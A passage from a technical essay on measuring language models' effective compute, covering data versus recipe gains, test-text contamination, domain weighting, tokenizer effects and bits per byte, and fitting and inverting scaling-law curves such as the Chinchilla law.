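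The law may help when a reference recipe has to move to a new corpus, for example because the old one has been withdrawn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues translated the old scaling law using only eight models trained on the new corpus, and got an R² of 0.986 to 0.991, compared with 0.987 to 0.992 using all 88. A new law fitted to the same eight models alone gave 0.45 to 0.975. But a high R² can still leave a large error in effective compute. When they predicted the HellaSwag loss of a large model on a new corpus, their best method was off by 1.2 per cent on average, and in the toy example an error of that size changes effective compute by about half.

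The choice of test text can also distort a comparison of two training corpora. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines models that another team trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections made mostly of web text. The two groups of models had the same HellaSwag score at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better with one test text and C4 with the other. Two models with the same loss on code may therefore differ considerably in their English abilities if their training data differ.

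### Better data or better methods

Better training data raises a model's multiplier just as a better optimizer does, and may well account for most of the increase. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs in which 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2 on ten benchmarks, depending on the corpus. This seven-point spread was larger than the gain from the architecture change that the paper was about.

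In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that tried to separate progress in model recipes from progress in training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose a public model recipe and a public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, while UltraFineWeb draws on far more of the web and filters it with trained classifiers. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination they used held-out text from its own corpus to find the best model size.

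One experiment compared models trained on different corpora and could not use loss, since any fixed test text would favour the corpora that resemble it. It used OLMES instead, a score over ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Its multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute at which the newer recipe or corpus first reached it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and six years of improvements in model recipes gave 3.7.

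The gains from the recipe and the corpus seemed largely independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding one effect for each explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores. Independent gains should multiply, here to about 44 times, but when the researchers changed recipe and corpus together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Either the gains overlap more than they seemed to, or some of the separate multipliers are too high.

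A benchmark score also favours some kinds of training text. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, and the researchers think the Pile's scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test set of papers and code might have reversed the order.

In one case, a recipe with a lower loss scored worse on the benchmark. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe had a lower loss than the older GPT-2 recipe on held-out FineWeb-Edu text but a lower OLMES score, although it had scored higher at the smaller budgets. The researchers suspect noise in OLMES, which is plausible because the order changed only at the largest budget. But one case isn't enough to rule out the other possibility, that the lower loss didn't help the model answer these questions.

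The researchers give several other caveats. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the recipe multipliers to be more uncertain than their error bars show. The figures for GPT-NeoX and the Pile rely on extrapolation, and choosing a different recipe or corpus for a given year could change the results considerably. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from careful filtering, while many improvements to model recipes only help in large runs or exist to keep such runs from failing. The experiment left out synthetic data, newly collected data and better tokenizers. The 12.0 and 3.7 are therefore estimates for small models on one set of questions, and the ratio between them could be quite different for frontier models.

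One practitioner claims more broadly that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. For example, Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. The practitioner attributes most of the difference to training data, much of it synthetic, that closely resembles what the benchmarks test, and thinks Llama 2 would probably still be better on obscure forum posts from 2008 or on old spam. If that is right, Qwen3's multiplier would be high on mathematics and code and much lower on ordinary web pages. The practitioner bases this argument on experience in the field, not measurements, and proposes testing it with the kind of experiment just described. That experiment's result agrees with the claim at small scale.

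To find how much of a multiplier comes from data, researchers can train the reference architecture on the new corpus, or the new architecture on the reference corpus, and measure the multiplier again. The second comparison is easier to interpret because both models then lie close to the same loss-to-loss curve.

### Keeping the test text out of the training data

If a model has memorised part of the test text, its loss is too low and its effective compute too high. If it has memorised 1 per cent of the test tokens so well that their loss is zero, its average loss falls by about 1 per cent, which corresponds to the 40 per cent difference in effective compute mentioned earlier. Contamination of the reference models lowers the reference curve, which makes every other model's effective compute too low.

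Public test text easily ends up in training data. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found that the Pile training corpus contains two-thirds of the evaluation sets of LibriSpeech, a standard speech recognition test. The leaked sentences made up about 300,000 of 300 billion tokens, or one in a million, so nobody would notice them by reading samples of the corpus.

Whoever trains the reference models can first remove any overlap between the training data and the held-out data. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Paloma* for a test collection covering 546 domains of English and code. They searched the training corpora for exact copies of test paragraphs, ignoring those shorter than 13 words or symbols, and deleted every document that contained one. This removed between 0.002 per cent of documents (from mC4-en, an English web corpus) and 2.75 per cent (from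 the Pile). The search misses copies with small changes, and they did not apply it to code, where short lines often recur by chance. The method is also more likely to delete long documents and often-quoted ones, such as famous speeches, but this is a minor drawback for a reference recipe.

An outside evaluator usually cannot search the measured model's training data for the test text, so the text has to be private or new. Private text stays out of training data for longer, but somebody has to keep it secret, and outsiders cannot check the losses. New text can be public. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests base models (models before any fine-tuning) on recently published text. It warns that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, that a new page may contain copies of old text, and that the test set has to be replaced as it ages, because later models may train on it.

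New text can favor the model with more recent training data. If the reference data ends in 2024 and the measured model's data ends in 2026, a test text from late 2026 may mention people, products and software that appear only in the measured model's data. The measured model's lower loss then partly reflects recent data, and its effective compute rises without any improvement in method. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the gap between the two models on new text with the gap on older private text. If the gap is much wider on the new text, recency is a likely cause.

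Whenever the test text changes, the evaluator has to run every reference model on the new version. This takes little compute if someone has kept the checkpoints, because no model has to be retrained. Effective-compute figures from two versions of a test set are not comparable until the evaluator has also measured the older models on the newer version.

For a published figure, I prefer to match losses on public text, so that anyone can rerun the measurement, and to check the result on a private or new set. A model that does much better on the public text was probably trained on some of it.

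### How much text to use

Text is plentiful, and a larger sample requires only more computing time. To choose sample sizes, Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 samples of each size from C4 and measured how much a model's perplexity varied between them. The variance was inversely proportional to the sample size. They chose about a million tokens for each source and 100,000 for each domain, assuming that other text behaves like C4.

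These sizes are meant for comparing perplexities, while effective compute needs more precision. Fortunately much of the noise cancels if every model is tested on exactly the same documents, because a sample that happens to be hard is hard for all of them. What remains is the variation in the gap between models. If d is the difference between M's loss and that of a reference model on one document, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

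s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of d across documents and n is the number of documents. With an invented s_d of 0.10, a hundred documents leave a standard error of 0.01, which is about 14 per cent of effective compute in the toy example. Ten thousand documents reduce it to a little over 1 per cent.

The number of documents in the held-out data matters more than the number of tokens. A million tokens of books may come from only a dozen or so authors, and tokens from the same book are not independent evidence. Magnusson and colleagues note that some of their domains, especially books, contain only dozens of documents. They also advise testing each document separately, because a model that reads several documents from one domain together can use the earlier ones to predict the later ones.

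### Choosing and weighting domains

Held-out text from several domains, not chosen to suit either model's training data, gives a fairer comparison than text from either model's corpus, as long as the reference corpus contains at least some text from each domain. Held-out text from the reference corpus gives a smooth curve, but it favors the reference recipe and so underestimates the effective compute of a model trained on other data. Text from the measured model's corpus has the opposite bias.

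A domain's label is a poor guide to its contents. Magnusson and colleagues found that a model trained only on C4 had a perplexity of 14 (a loss of 2.6) on academic papers from one collection and 391,171 (a loss of 12.9) on papers from another. The papers in the second collection still contained their typesetting code, which C4's filters remove. A single domain like this can dominate an average, especially an average of perplexities.

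There are two obvious ways to combine domains. An evaluator can average the losses with fixed weights, do the same for the reference models, and invert the averaged curve once. Or the evaluator can invert each domain's curve separately and take the weighted geometric mean of the results:

ln C_eff = Σ wᵢ ln Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the effective compute on domain i and the weights wᵢ add up to one. The two methods give different answers. For model Q, with a loss of 3.00 on prose and 1.045 on code:

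| Weight on code | Average the losses, then invert | Invert each domain, then take the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| 75% | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP |

For the middle row, Q's average loss is (3.00 + 1.045)/2, or 2.02. The reference recipe averages 2.15 at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.925 at 10²², and its averaged curve passes through 2.02 at 3.3 × 10²¹. Q took 10²² FLOP to train, so averaging the losses gives a multiplier of 0.33. The geometric mean of 10²¹ and 10²³ is 10²², so using that instead gives a multiplier of 1.

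The methods differ because averaging losses adds a hidden weight. If sᵢ is the rate at which the reference loss on domain i falls as ln C grows, then for small differences between domains

ln C_eff ≈ Σ wᵢsᵢ ln Cᵢ / Σ wᵢsᵢ

Domains with steeper loss curves count for more. In the toy table, loss falls twice as fast on prose as on code, so a nominal 50:50 split gives effective weights of about 67:33. In *Paloma*, the domain that gained most from a larger model typically improved about twice as fast as the one that gained least, so effective weights this uneven are realistic.

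The geometric mean avoids this. It also gives the same answer if domains measure loss in different units, since a change of units affects a domain's curve and the model's loss on it equally. But it requires every domain's curve to be invertible. In *Paloma*, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains with more training, and the one trained on mC4-en got worse on 43. Effective compute has no clear meaning on such domains, and where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. Averaged losses are less sensitive to flat curves, because a domain with a small sᵢ has little influence on the average.

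The geometric mean over a modest number of broad domains is the better headline figure, if the evaluator has first checked that the reference loss falls steadily on each domain as compute grows. Hundreds of narrow domains would include too many where the reference loss stays flat or rises. The evaluator should fix the domains and weights before measuring any model, and should publish the separate values next to the mean. A reader who sees only "10²² FLOP" for Q would think it was an average model and miss that it is ten times better than the reference recipe at code and ten times worse at prose.

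## Comparing models that use different tokenizers

Held-out loss is an average per token, so two models' losses are comparable only if both split the test text into the same tokens. Models from different developers often split it differently. A tokenizer turns text into a sequence of entries from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte pair encoding (BPE). They start with the 256 possible bytes, find the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, add that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeat until the vocabulary is large enough. GPT-2's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3's has 128,000, and Gemma 3's has 262,000.

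A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text usually takes fewer of them. According to *Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2024), Llama 3's tokenizer cuts the Pile into about 85 per cent as many tokens as Llama 2's. But a longer token is harder to predict because it contains more text. Suppose two models both give the phrase "New York" a probability of 0.009. The model that reads the phrase as two tokens has an average loss of 2.36 per token, while the model that reads it as a single token has a loss of 4.71, although both predict the phrase equally well.

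On the Pile, a loss of 2.00 per token with Llama 2's tokenizer is therefore equivalent to a loss of 2.35 with Llama 3's. In the toy example, a gap of that size corresponds to more than a hundredfold difference in compute. An unreported change of tokenizer can make a series of losses impossible to interpret. Such a change is suspected in a series that OpenAI published.

### Bits per byte

The solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. Suppose a text has B bytes, a tokenizer cuts it into n tokens, and the model's average loss is L nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The total loss is nL nats. Dividing by B gives nats per byte, and dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits:

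bits per byte = nL / (B ln 2) = L / (T ln 2)

Here T = B/n is the average number of bytes per token. Model A has a loss of 1.90 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4.0 bytes per token, so its loss is 1.90/(4.0 × 0.693), or about 0.685 bits per byte. Model B has a loss of 2.00 nats per token at 4.4 bytes per token, or about 0.656 bits per byte. Model B predicts this text better, although its loss per token is higher.

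The evaluator has to measure T on the test text itself, separately for each tokenizer and each domain. A 1 per cent error in T changes effective compute as much as a 1 per cent error in the loss.

### What the conversion leaves unsettled

A tokenizer has one default way to split a text, but a model could also produce the same text from other tokens, for example "token" from "tok" and "en". The model's probability for the text is the sum of its probabilities for all these tokenizations. Evaluators normally score only the default one, so the measured loss is slightly too high.

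This error is usually small. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) estimated how GPT-2 divides its probability among different tokenizations of Wikipedia text. The default tokenization had more than 99.9 per cent of the probability for 90 per cent of the blocks of text, which were mostly single words. It had less than half for 0.7 per cent of blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) likewise found that the default had nearly all the probability for most strings tested. If the default has half the probability of a word, the loss on that word is too high by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If one word in a hundred is like this and the average loss is 3 nats per word, the total loss is too high by about 0.2 per cent, which is equivalent to less than 10 per cent of effective compute in the toy example. The reference models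 have a similar error, so part of it cancels. Text full of rare technical words needs more caution. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) found that the error tends to be larger where the tokenizer is less certain how to split the text, with a rank correlation of 0.57 in English and 0.49 in German.

Context length also affects the comparison. A window of 2,048 tokens holds about 8,200 bytes for model A and about 9,000 for model B. The first bytes of a passage are the hardest to predict because little text comes before them, so windows of equal length in tokens favour the tokenizer with longer tokens. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, avoided this by giving every model 8,192 bytes. They suggest that matching windows in tokens may help explain why an earlier team found that larger models need larger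 vocabularies. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found that bytes per token stay almost constant within a book or scientific paper, for the tokenizers of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, so an evaluator can convert window lengths with a single factor for each document.

Many models are also trained with special tokens that mark where a document starts and ends. An end marker adds to the loss but not to the byte count. On a 1,000-byte document, model A's total loss is 250 × 1.90, or 475 nats. If predicting the end marker adds another 5 nats and the evaluator includes them, the loss rises by about 1 per cent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models with two versions of GPT-2's tokenizer, only one of which explicitly adds these markers, and the difference visibly shifted the relation between losses on different texts. A small difference in vocabulary had little effect.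 The evaluator should give each model the start marker it was trained with, but count only the losses on the text.

Some tokenizers alter the text before splitting it into tokens, for instance by removing repeated spaces or replacing unusual characters. The model then predicts an easier text than the one whose bytes the evaluator counted. The evaluator can detect this by turning the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original file byte for byte. Some experimental tokenizers also have tokens that span two documents, which can cause a similar problem. Tokenizing each document separately prevents this.

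Bits per byte are not comparable between languages. UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, uses one byte for most English letters, two for Cyrillic and three for Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models for six languages with 10²⁰ FLOP each, and estimated the lowest loss for each language. They also measured how many bytes each language needs to express the same sentences, relative to English:

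| Language | Bytes for the same content | Bits per byte | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| French | 1.2 | 0.795 | 0.95 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 0.602 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.461 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.337 | 0.88 |

The Hindi model's loss per byte is about a third of the English model's, but the two need similar numbers of bits for the same content (last column). As a check, the team inserted a meaningless byte after every byte of English text, and the loss per byte fell from 0.960 to 0.492. Such differences in byte count don't affect effective compute in a single language, because the reference recipe and the measured model are tested on the same bytes. In a multilingual test set, however, an average over all bytes gives extra weight to languages that need more bytes. Inverting each language's curve separately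 and taking the geometric mean of the results, as recommended above for domains, avoids this.

### The tokenizer is part of the recipe

Bits per byte puts the losses in the same unit, but one tokenizer can still be better than another. The training compute for each byte of text is the compute per token divided by the bytes per token, and the vocabulary affects both. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, used a formula in which the compute per token is proportional to

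lh² × (1 + s/(6h) + V/(16lh))

for a model with l layers, width h, context length s and vocabulary size V. The 1 represents the main matrix multiplications in the layers, the second term attention, and the third the output layer. For 12 layers of width 512, the third term is 0.08 with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 2.7 with 262,144, so the output layer then takes more compute than everything else in a short-context model. For 24 layers of width 2,048, it is only 0.33 with the larger vocabulary.

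*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) tested models of these two shapes. In the smaller shape, switching from the smallest of these vocabularies to the largest increased the number of parameters from 47 million to 307 million and the training time per byte by 84 per cent. Loss was lowest with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens in the smaller shape and about 65,000 in the larger. The smaller models' losses differed by less than 2 per cent, which the paper calls negligible. A difference of that size would matter for effective compute, because in the toy example a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. However, these runs don't give a multiplier for the tokenizer, because all the small models trained for the same number of steps, not with the same compute.

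The most familiar estimate of a tokenizer's effect on training compute comes from Ali and colleagues, who trained 24 models with 2.6 billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer. They found that using a tokenizer designed for English on several European languages can raise training compute by up to 68 per cent, because it cuts words in those languages into many short pieces. This figure measures the extra compute needed to process the same words, not to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues list a 1.68-fold gain for tokenizers from the literature, but consider it highly uncertain and leave it out of their totals. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) still applies the formula to tokenizers for a Portuguese model with about a billion parameters.

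Limisiewicz and colleagues provide a newer and more suitable comparison, because they fixed the compute and looked for the best model size with each tokenizer. These are the lowest losses they obtained on English web text, in bits per byte:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Single characters | BPE with 90% of its vocabulary disabled | Ordinary BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
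| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.956 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.898 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Bytes per token | 1.01 | 3.71 | 4.57 | 6.16 |

*SuperBPE* (2025) introduced a tokenizer of the same name whose tokens can span several words. Matching losses in the table gives each tokenizer a compute multiplier. A model using single characters needs 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the loss that a model using the reduced BPE vocabulary reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP, so the reduced vocabulary has a multiplier of five. Interpolating between all the budgets the team tested gives ordinary BPE a multiplier over single characters of about eight at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about six at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) also found that byte-level models need more compute than BPE models, and that the gap narrows towards 10²² FLOP.

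The differences between practical tokenizers are smaller but not negligible. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, SuperBPE only does as well as ordinary BPE would with about 1.3 × 10²¹. The reduced vocabulary starts behind ordinary BPE and ends very slightly ahead. Limisiewicz and colleagues don't rely on that small lead, but their fitted curves also favour shorter tokens as compute grows. They used the same learning rate throughout, so better tuning could change these multipliers.

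These results also affect the token-to-parameter rule in the reference recipe. For English, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per non-embedding parameter with every tokenizer, which is about 13 tokens per parameter for ordinary BPE and 10 for SuperBPE. If a reference recipe has to change its tokenizer, the ratio of bytes to parameters should stay the same and the ratio of tokens to parameters should change.

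A better tokenizer improves the training recipe, so it should raise the model's effective compute. Some researchers would rather remove the tokenizer's influence. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that bits per byte favours some tokenizers even before any training. An untrained model that gives all V tokens the same probability has a loss of ln V per token, or log₂V/T bits per byte, where T is the average number of bytes per token. On English web text, this loss is lowest with a BPE vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, at 3.24 bits per byte, and rises to 3.93 with a million tokens. Released BPE and SuperBPE tokenizers differ by 0.88 bits per byte, though both have 200,000 tokens. BPE gives common strings their own tokens, so choosing tokens at random produces common strings more often than choosing bytes at random.

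Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that, when untrained models make different predictions, no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score, models with the same predictions get the same score, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third. That is the right one to give up here because models that predict the text equally well must have the same effective compute. If an evaluator made untrained models tie by subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score, two models with identical predictions could have different effective compute.

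A common alternative, the unigram-normalized loss, has this fault. It subtracts the loss of a simple model that knows only how often each token occurs, then averages per token again. Its supporters reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, but their models differed greatly in size. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences between model sizes, the correlation was 0.057.

### Converting before inverting

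Before inverting the reference curve, the evaluator should convert both the curve and the measured model's loss to bits per byte on the same raw bytes. If all the reference models share a tokenizer, the evaluator can convert an existing curve for that text without refitting it, by dividing its irreducible loss E and constant k by T ln 2, where T is the reference tokenizer's bytes per token on that text. The scaling exponent stays the same.

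Suppose the toy reference recipe averages 4.0 bytes per token, and a new model has a loss of 2.74 nats per token at 4.4 bytes per token. Reading 2.74 directly off the toy curve gives an effective compute of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The new model's loss converts to 0.898 bits per byte, which the reference recipe reaches at 10²³ FLOP, so skipping the conversion would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of about 14.

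## Fitting the reference curve and reading off effective compute

Once the recipe, the test text and the unit of loss are settled, the measurement has seven steps:

1. Train a ladder of models with the reference recipe, making each budget a few times larger than the last.
2. At each budget, keep the lowest loss that the recipe reaches with any split between parameters and tokens.
3. Fit L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ) to those losses.
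4. Predict the loss of a larger reference run that the fit did not use, and compare.
5. Measure the new model's loss L on the same text.
6. Invert the curve: C_eff = (k/(L − E))^(1/γ).
7. Refit the curve to resampled data many times and report the range of answers.

Step 6 is one line of algebra. Most of the error comes from fitting the curve and extrapolating it far beyond the fitted runs.

### From a ladder to a frontier

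The curve should give the lowest loss the recipe can reach at each compute budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated this frontier in three ways in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute. Second, they trained many model sizes at each of nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and took its lowest point as the frontier. Third, they fitted the two-variable law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the final losses and calculated the frontier from it.

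Picking the lowest of several noisy losses favours lucky runs and puts the frontier slightly too low. Fitting a parabola to neighbouring runs smooths out the noise, although *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) warns of systematic biases in such fits. These biases matter less for measuring effective compute than for choosing a model size, because the loss hardly changes with model size near its minimum.

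In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used a method that takes less compute. They trained 435 small models at 20 tokens per parameter, discarded those that did worse than the frontier, and kept four sizes that followed the overall trend. They also removed a group of runs between 5.2 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP whose losses were too low for the trend, probably because their batch sizes gave them more updates than neighbouring runs. Removing such runs is defensible, but an evaluator who does so should report it, since removing good reference runs inflates every multiplier.

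### Fitting the curve

Most researchers fit the logarithm of the loss and use a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a single bad run has limited influence. The fit can get stuck in a poor solution, so they start it from many points and keep the best result. The usual grid for the two-variable law, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out, has 4,500 starting points.

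If the curve depends only on compute, there is a simpler way to check whether the runs determine E. For any fixed E, ln(L − E) is a straight line in ln C, so an evaluator can fit a line for each of a series of E values and compare how well the lines fit. If the quality of the fit hardly changes, the runs do not determine E.

This is a common problem. McLeish and colleagues call the fit ill-conditioned because the curve becomes so flat. In fits to their AdamW runs, Ferbach and colleagues got an exponent γ of 0.048 when they capped E at 0.11 and 0.074 when they let E rise to 1.05. The two curves nearly agree at their largest run, which used 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but a loss of 2.0 corresponds to about 7 × 10²² FLOP on one and 2.3 × 10²³ on the other.

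Ferbach and colleagues argue that one power law is not enough, and add a second term that falls at a different rate. This raised R² from 0.997 to above 0.9999. But a single power law reached 0.9998 when they left the embedding table and output layer out of the compute count, so much of the curvature may come from how they counted operations. A curve with five constants can also fit a short ladder of runs too easily. Refitting without the smallest runs is a sensible test. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature, and their law fitted runs below 10²¹ FLOP less well than larger ones.

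A close fit to the ladder doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the two-variable law on runs with up to 1,024 times more compute than the fitted ones, and the law's average error was about ten times as large on those runs as on the fitted ones. Gadre and colleagues had more success using five small runs, which took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, to predict the losses of two models that took up to 300 times as much. If an evaluator plans to extend the curve by a factor of 100, the held-back run should ideally use about 100 times as much compute as the largest fitted run.

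### Interpolating between neighbouring runs

If the new model's loss falls within the ladder's range, the evaluator can interpolate between reference runs instead of using the fitted law. Qiu and colleagues interpolate linearly between neighbouring AdamW runs after taking logarithms of both loss and compute. Ferbach and colleagues describe interpolating linearly without taking logarithms, which gives quite different answers.

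Suppose AdamW follows the single power law that Ferbach and colleagues fitted, and a new optimizer has a true compute multiplier of 1.40 at every scale. Their two largest budgets are 2.2 × 10²⁰ and 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The methods would give these multipliers:

| Method | New optimizer run at 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | New optimizer run at 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines on logarithmic axes | 1.41 | 1.39 |
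| Straight lines on ordinary axes | 1.70 | 1.18 |

On linear axes, the reference curve lies below the straight line between two runs, so reading the multiplier from that line makes it too high. Beyond the largest run, the extended line falls too fast, so the multiplier is too low. If the team's code follows its written description, its published multipliers contain these errors.

Interpolation on logarithmic axes requires no estimate of E. But it uses only two runs, so noise in either one directly affects the result, whereas a fitted curve averages the noise over the whole ladder of runs. Qiu and colleagues estimate that repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 0.1 per cent in final loss. Where loss falls as the 0.04 power of compute, that difference in loss corresponds to about 2.5 per cent of compute, so a multiplier of 1.02 or 1.03 could easily be noise.

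For models a little beyond the ladder, Qiu and colleagues extend the line through the last two runs. This fails over longer distances because a straight line on logarithmic axes keeps falling toward zero, with no irreducible loss to level it off. On the Chinchilla curve described next, a line through runs at 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP reaches a loss of 1.90 at 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while the curve reaches that loss at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Interpolation is therefore better inside a dense ladder, but a fitted law is necessary well beyond it.

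### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published these constants for the two-variable law: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They are only an illustration here, because they apply to one recipe and one body of text. They were fitted to smoothed training losses, which is acceptable because no model trained on the same text twice.

With C = 6ND, the best model size is

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α + β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

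Putting N_opt and the matching number of tokens back into the law gives

L = 1.69 + 814·(C/6)^(−0.154)

and solving for C gives

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The 6.5 is 1/γ. A model with a loss of 1.95 nats has an effective compute of 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If its successor has a loss of 1.90, its effective compute is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The effective-compute step is

(0.26/0.21)^6.5 ≈ 4

The constant 5.4 × 10¹⁹ cancels, so the step depends only on the two losses, E and the exponent.

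### How errors in loss become errors in compute

Differentiating L − E = k·C^(−γ) gives dL = −γ(L − E)·dC/C. For a small error δL in the loss, the relative error in effective compute is therefore approximately

δC/C ≈ δL / (γ(L − E))

At a loss of 1.90, an error of 0.005 nats gives 0.005/(0.154 × 0.21), or about 15 per cent. The same error matters more as the loss approaches E:

| Loss (nats) | L − E | Effective compute (FLOP) | Error from 0.005 nats |
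|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.51 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 6% |
| 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10% |
| 1.90 | 0.21 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 15% |
| 1.80 | 0.11 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
| 1.75 | 0.06 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 54% |

So measuring a better model's effective compute requires a more precise measurement of loss, which takes more test documents and more careful handling of tokenizers. When the error in loss is large, the approximation is too rough, and the evaluator should instead invert the curve at both ends of the loss interval.

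Random variation between training runs counts as an error only when judging a recipe, not one finished model. Qiu and colleagues found that loss varied by 0.1 per cent between runs, which at a loss of 1.90 is about 0.002 nats, or 6 per cent of effective compute.

### The disputed irreducible loss

An error in E can do far more damage. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the published constants by recovering the data from a figure in the original paper. They read model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour, to an accuracy of about 0.01. After dropping five outliers, they had 240 runs and fitted

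L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error of E was 0.03. The published constants fitted the same runs much worse, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. Their optimizer had also stopped too early because they averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, as the team has confirmed. *Ambiguous Fits* still averages the penalty and uses the optimizer's default settings, so anyone who copies that method should check that the fit has converged.

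The refit is more credible than the published law. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla and the one their other two methods support, while their published law implies about 70. But the refit gives very different values of effective compute:

| Reference curve | E | 1/γ | Effective compute at a loss of 1.90 (FLOP) | Step from 1.95 to 1.90 |
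|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 1.69 | 6.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 |
| Published constants before rounding | 1.693 | 6.46 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 |
| E raised to 1.8, exponent held | 1.80 | 6.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 14 |
| E raised to 1.8, curve refitted | 1.80 | 5.65 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.9 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 5.61 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 |

Raising E to 1.8 without changing anything else lifts the whole curve by 0.11 nats, so it no longer passes through the reference runs. In the row below, the curve again matches the published one at 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest and highest of the nine budgets. The smaller 1/γ offsets part of the change, so the step is about 10 instead of 14. Both values are far from 4, although the two models' losses have not changed.

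*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* gives a more extreme example. It refits the law to 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP, and gets E = 1.893 when it fits the logarithm of the loss and E = 1.905 when it fits the loss itself. With the lower value, a loss of 1.90 corresponds to nearly 10³⁰ FLOP. With the higher value, that loss has no effective compute because it is below E. Runs of this size therefore can't determine the effective compute for a loss of 1.90.

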